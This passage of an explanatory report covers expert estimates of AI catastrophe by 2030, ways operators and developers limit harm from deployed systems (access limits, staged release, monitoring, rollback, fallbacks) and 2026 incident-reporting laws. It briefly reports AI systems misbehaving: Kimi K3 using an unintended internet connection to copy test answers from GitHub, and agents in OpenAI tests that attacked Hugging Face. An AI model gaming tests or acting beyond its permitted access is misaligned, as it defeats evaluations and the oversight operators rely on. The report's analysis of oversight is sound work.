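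*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

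For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, classed harm as "catastrophic", the top level, if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or an outcome such as global democratic collapse.

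For "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", participants assigned an average of 21.5% to the catastrophic level when they assumed no new safeguards. This is not the chance that AI gains dangerous capabilities, nor is it the chance of millions of deaths, because a $100 billion loss that killed nobody would also count as catastrophic. The figure for cyberattacks and weapons was 21.0%. Both figures fell to about 12% when participants assumed pragmatic safeguards.

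An average can hide a lot of disagreement. If four people say 5% and a fifth says 90%, the average is 22%, although none of them thinks the chance is close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that participants differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The 95% interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

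Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe without new safeguards. Adding these probabilities, or multiplying them as if they were independent, would be wrong because the categories overlap. For example, a virus designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers didn't ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

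There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to take part. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those forecasts concerned 800 million deaths, so they don't settle whether the estimates here are too high. The researchers also found their results consistent with those on forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", which means the true figure could be about 2% instead of 21.5%.

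The study's percentages are too high for systems already in use, because participants were free to assume better models and the researchers chose a five-year period partly to allow for jumps in capability. But the catastrophic level leaves out most of what counts as mass harm in this report, which makes the percentages too low as estimates of mass harm. The hypothetical benefits agency's $540 million loss would be one level lower, as would the unlawful debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, judged by their financial cost. The study therefore doesn't give a usable probability of mass harm from current AI.

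Estimates from individuals need the same care. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one person's view about human extinction, a far worse outcome than the MIT panel's threshold for a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that the researcher, Evan Hubinger, considered current models low-risk.

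### How much of the risk depends on better models

Hubinger's two judgements are consistent if the worst dangers come from systems that don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects such systems soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

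If they are right, an assessment of today's models could soon miss most of the danger. To kill millions of people, an attacker or an AI system would have to overcome obstacles that have so far stopped everyone. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* gives the example of a cyberattack on the American power grid, which would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. An AI system that could do expert research, plan for months and adapt to every defence might make an attack on that scale possible, whereas giving today's models to more people might not.

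AI's progress in hacking supports this view. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long a human expert would need to do the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded its projections. Even at the February rate, it would increase eightfold in just over 14 months. But greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. The grid may have escaped a catastrophic attack because those able to carry one out had no reason to, in which case better models would add less to the risk.

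In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on changes in people and organisations. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

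The cases already described provide plenty of evidence for this. A model that is fairly harmless when it drafts letters becomes dangerous when it can stop payments. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw in autumn 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers a far more extreme subject, but it likewise argues that limited systems can become hard to control once people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Resilience also helps against dangers nobody predicted, because a tested backup is just as useful after an attack as after an accident.

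A hospital may need years to replace old software and train staff. If the AI Futures Project's dates are even roughly right, many institutions will not be ready in time. Competition may also lead organisations to hand important work to AI systems before they have adapted.

A third group thinks the argument about the future distracts from harm already happening. One participant in the MIT study listed biased court assessments, medical triage and AI-written scams, and commented, "These risks don't depend on speculative breakthroughs." When Saeri and colleagues tested their questionnaire, they had to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks were already estimated to cost more than $10 billion a year. Much of that damage probably comes from many separate crimes, so it wouldn't count as mass harm.

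Another participant described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The formula is simple statistics, but a trained model could make the same error. The participant also asked what the deaths should be compared with. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients couldn't get, removing the formula might not save them. Anyone who claims that present systems do serious harm has to make this comparison as well as count bad outcomes.

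The three views conflict less once we separate harms by size. Existing AI could wrongly take income from hundreds of thousands of people if it had authority over their payments. Killing millions probably requires more capable AI, or at least a combination of skill, materials and determination that no attacker has yet had. The remaining disagreement is about harms between these two sizes, such as an attack on hospitals that kills thousands, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

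The capability view would gain support if serious harm repeatedly occurred within weeks of a new model's release, and older models failed at the same tasks when researchers gave them the same tools, time and money. Researchers could also follow one open-weight model for several years. If the harm it caused per task stayed low while newer models did much more damage, capability would probably be the main cause.

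Kapoor and colleagues' view would look stronger if harm from that old model kept growing as organisations gave it more authority, if organisations using the same model had very different accident rates, or if well-prepared organisations kept their losses low while attackers' models improved. To show that present systems already do mass harm, investigators would need to find large numbers of unreported wrongful decisions or deaths, and show that the people affected would have been better off without the system.

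The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit the first two views about equally well. Investigators could learn more by establishing which model each attacker used.

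## Limiting the harm from systems in use

Operators can't make a model free of faults, but they can limit what a fault affects and how long it lasts. The evidence for most measures that do this comes from individual failures, which can show that a measure would have helped in one case but not how much it helps on average.

### What a system can touch, and whether anyone can undo it

The operator first has to decide what access the system needs. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne warns that once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems, "the blast radius of a mistake can increase significantly". Limiting access is a strong protection against unexpected behaviour because it works whatever the model does. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to search GitHub for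 the answers to a test. Without the connection, it would have had to solve the problem or fail.

Limiting a system's access also helps against misuse. The fraudster in the benefits office example would have failed if the assistant had been unable to change bank accounts.

The main drawback of limiting an agent's access is that it interrupts people. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and 2% of them need a permission it lacks, an employee who spends five minutes on each request loses 100 minutes a day. An employee tired of these requests may defeat the measure by granting the agent permanent access to everything it has ever asked for. Permissions that expire after each task prevent this build-up. But limits on access don't help when the system needs to be able to take the harmful action to do its job. For example, an assistant that decides benefit claims must be able to refuse them, so it can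 also refuse valid ones.

The operator can add a delay before actions like that. The national benefits agency could keep paying people for a month after warning them that their payments will stop. This would give them time to object, whether the cause is a wrong income limit or a misread payslip. If 10,000 people a month really have lost their entitlement, the extra payments cost up to $9 million a month. The delay is useless if nobody reads the objections, and some harms, such as a leaked medical record, cannot be undone.

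Harm is harder to undo when an AI agent causes it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied automated repairs, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Reversing only the last action would leave the earlier damage in place, so the operator needs a way to restore the whole system to an earlier point.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

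Suppose an operator with 10 million users makes a change that seriously harms one user in 10,000. If everyone gets the change at once, it harms about 1,000 people. If the operator releases it to 1% of users first and catches the fault at that stage, it harms about 10.

The difficulty is catching it. Ten people among 100,000 may not know one another or realise that the change caused the harm. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the operator will probably hear nothing:

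| Share of users with the change | People harmed | Expected reports | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | Practically zero |

An operator that goes straight from 1% to everyone would therefore harm about 600 people on average, even if a single report were always enough to stop the release. Adding a stage at 10% would reduce the average to about 70.

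Statistics may not reveal the fault at the first stage either. If one user in 1,000 would have suffered the same kind of harm anyway, the operator should expect 100 cases among the first 100,000 users, give or take about 10. Ten extra cases caused by the fault would look like chance. Among all 10 million users, the expected number would be 10,000, give or take about 100, and the 1,000 extra cases would be obvious.

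Staged release works best against configuration errors and unexpected behaviour that show up quickly. It can also expose obvious misuse. If X had given Grok's image editing to 1% of its users, and they had behaved like the rest, those users would have produced roughly 30,000 sexualised images in 11 days. But staged release may miss a careful attacker, who can wait until everyone has the new version.

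When an operator releases a change in stages, the first users to receive it have to resemble the rest. A benefits agency that starts with its own employees, who all receive monthly payslips, won't find a fault that affects people paid weekly. Slow harm can also go unnoticed until after the last stage, and users may like a harmful change, as they did in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Releasing in stages also delays improvements. When the change repairs a security flaw, the last users to receive it stay exposed for longer.

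### Noticing harm and stopping it

Ordinary monitoring detects technical faults, such as crashes and slow replies. An assistant that applies the wrong income limit to benefit claims causes none of these. To notice the harm, the agency using it has to track what happens to claimants, for instance how many are refused, how many appeal and how many win their appeals.

An organisation using an AI system can also recheck a random sample of its refusals every month. Reinvestigating 200 refusals at two hours each would take two or three people working full time. If 1% of refusals were wrong, a month's sample would have a 13% chance of containing no wrong ones. These checks are good at finding configuration errors and unexpected behaviour, but less good at finding misuse, because the victims may be another organisation's customers. Monitoring also fails when it raises so many false alarms that staff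 stop paying attention.

People who notice harm need to know that they are allowed to act on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for dealing with dangerous models after release, recommends that developers decide beforehand which signals should trigger a response and who has the authority to order it. It also suggests automatic responses where people would be too slow, and a way for people to step in when no alarm has gone off. The plan draws partly on Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. Amazon gave its customer-support staff similar power to withdraw a product after reports of defects.

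An operator can apply the same idea. The benefits agency might decide that if refusals double within a week, the assistant immediately goes back to drafting decisions for caseworkers, and that any caseworker can order this change without asking a manager. A rule like this helps whether the harm comes from a configuration error, unexpected behaviour or misuse.

A rule written beforehand for when to stop a system makes people justify continuing rather than stopping. It wouldn't guarantee a good decision. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

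False alarms are the main drawback of stopping a system as a precaution. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine or drug was responsible. AstraZeneca then needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue. An operator that expects a slow restart may hesitate to stop its system, so the plan for stopping it should also cover how to resume.

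### A manual fallback and a second supplier

Operators can stop a system much more easily if they have something to use in its place. O'Brien and colleagues list an older model, ordinary software and human staff as possible fallbacks. These shorten the harm but don't prevent faults, whether the harm comes from a configuration error, unexpected behaviour or misuse.

People are the most independent fallback, but also the most expensive, since the operator has to keep paying and training staff it rarely needs. They also lose practice because they rarely do the work. Switching the system off for a day every few months would show whether the remaining staff can cope, while the operator can still switch it back on if they can't.

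A second supplier costs less, but protects mainly against an outage or a sudden withdrawal. The research on correlated errors suggests that it may make the same mistakes as the first. It may also be unable to serve everyone who switches to it at once. If 1,000 hospitals share the same main supplier and the same backup, and the main supplier fails, the backup could face 1,000 new customers within an hour.

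O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a fallback is a poor substitute for limiting AI's role from the start. Fallbacks are much better suited to problems like a payment arriving a week late than to decisions that can't be reversed.

### What a developer can do after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has many choices short of switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five groups, which can be combined:

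- **Users:** block particular people, or keep access only for an approved list.
- **Amount of use:** limit how many requests each user can send or how many applications can use the model.
- **Functions:** filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider, or restrict fine-tuning and independent action.
- **Uses:** ban high-stakes applications or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, disconnect its power, or delete it.

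The developer can also roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Rolling back is quick, but it works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once when nobody is sure which ones have the fault.

In one invented case, a company raises the number of requests users can send each hour. The model hasn't changed, but agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. A developer can reverse this kind of harm without retraining the model.

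Companies do use these powers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses that news articles reported after AI incidents. In each of three incident databases, between 19.5% and 25.2% of the classified records mentioned a restriction or withdrawal. This broad category includes both OpenAI blocking ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, after an order from the data protection authority, and OpenAI adding reminders to take breaks. The percentages exclude records with no reported response, and the study didn't check whether companies did what they announced or whether the measures worked.

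A model is harder to withdraw when other products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of offensive output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products could have come to depend on either model in that time. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their software could break those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. The developer would also lose money, and its customers might move to a less careful competitor.

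Contracts can reduce this obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to reserve the right to restrict a model and to require customers in safety-critical work to keep a fallback. Customers would have to pay for the fallback, and those that most need one may be the least able to afford it. For example, a hospital without a full-time security team is unlikely to have spare staff to take over its AI system's work.

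Open-weight models are a harder obstacle because the developer cannot switch them off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude them from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Such models can also weaken control over closed ones. In the paper's other invented case, criminals use a leaked model to find ways round another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company withdraws its own model even from approved customers, because the criminals could hijack their accounts, but the leaked model stays in circulation.

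### Defences that don't depend on the model

When nobody can recall a model, defenders have to protect the things an attacker wants to reach. Organisations can install security updates, keep tested backups and confirm changes of bank details by phone. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences work whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no AI.

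Defences are also unevenly spread. In the earlier example, attackers with AI broke into 800 of a country's 10,000 badly defended organisations in a year. Bringing 5,000 of those organisations up to a good standard would prevent about 400 break-ins, unless the attackers simply turned to the other 5,000. Many small organisations can't do this alone, but 50 hospitals, for example, could share one security team. Automatic updates would be cheaper still, though a faulty update could disable many organisations at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

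O'Brien and colleagues note that companies supplying computing power may be able to help monitor a model or shut it down. This could also help against people who run an open-weight model on rented hardware, but it wouldn't stop someone who owns the hardware or uses a smaller model.

Governments can ban a use even when they can't recall a model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an EU ban on "nudifier" systems and systems that produce child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. It also covers general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if such output is foreseeable and repeatable. The European Union adds in the recitals to the amending regulation that providers should correct misuse they learn about, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, and mentions open-source releases. The ban applies to people who use a system to make such material,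 too. Police may struggle to find someone who does this on a home computer, but app stores and payment companies can cut off those who sell the capability as a service.

### What the laws require, and of whom

Most of the new duties fall on developers, and several have not started:

| Law | Who has to act | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, with some duties for operators | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
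| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Law starts January 1, 2027; audits a year later |

Under EU rules, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, which may be neither the model's developer nor the operator. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers ten days to report an incident if someone has died, and two days if it involves a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the provider or, in some cases, the operator becomes aware of the incident.

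Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that operators also have duties under the Commission's draft guidance. An operator that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Providers must tell the authorities before they investigate in ways that alter the system and could hide the cause. Anyone who needs to stop a harmful system quickly should therefore save its logs and settings first.

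The start date for these reports is less clear than the deadlines. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives August 2, 2026 as the general start date for parts of the Act that did not yet apply. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the postponed duties. If that is right, providers of systems that decide on benefits or credit won't have to report until December 2027.

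Systems already in use may escape the high-risk requirements for even longer. Orrick explains that the requirements will cover a system sold before the new start date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting the requirements, although an old system can do as much harm as a new one.

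The American laws don't apply to ordinary operators. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the attorney general announced a team dedicated to enforcing the law.

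Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with the same maximum fines as New York's. A developer could pass an audit while one of its customers cut off thousands of people's benefits, because the audit covers only the developer's compliance.

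### Whether reporting will teach anyone much

Supporters see these laws as a way to learn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure has already worked this way once, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models and it found some. A legal duty could produce such disclosures from companies that would rather stay silent.

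OpenAI and Anthropic told the public what had happened, but New York will keep its reports confidential. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) requires only a yearly summary of anonymised information, starting in 2028. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators compare cases, but it wouldn't alert operators whose systems have the same fault. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use, but the state could still warn affected operators privately.

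The more serious objection is that the laws don't cover most of the harm. New York's definition of a reportable incident would exclude PocketOS's deleted database, Grok's sexualised images and a wrong income limit at a benefits agency. The agent break-ins of 2026 might qualify, but only under the clause on models that deceive their developers.

The EU's rules cover more of these harms, but their reporting threshold is open to interpretation. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of assessing serious incidents uniformly as a key problem. A reporting deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the harm, which took nearly two years in the case of the people wrongly accused by Michigan's MiDAS software.

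Both sides have a point, because the laws address different dangers from the ones that have hurt the most people so far. Reports from frontier developers could give early warning of dangerous behaviour in a model that thousands of operators use. To find wrongful decisions, governments would have to impose a duty on the operators that make them. If an agency or company uses AI to make decisions about many people's income, housing or medical care, governments could require it to recheck a random sample of those decisions and publish the error rate.
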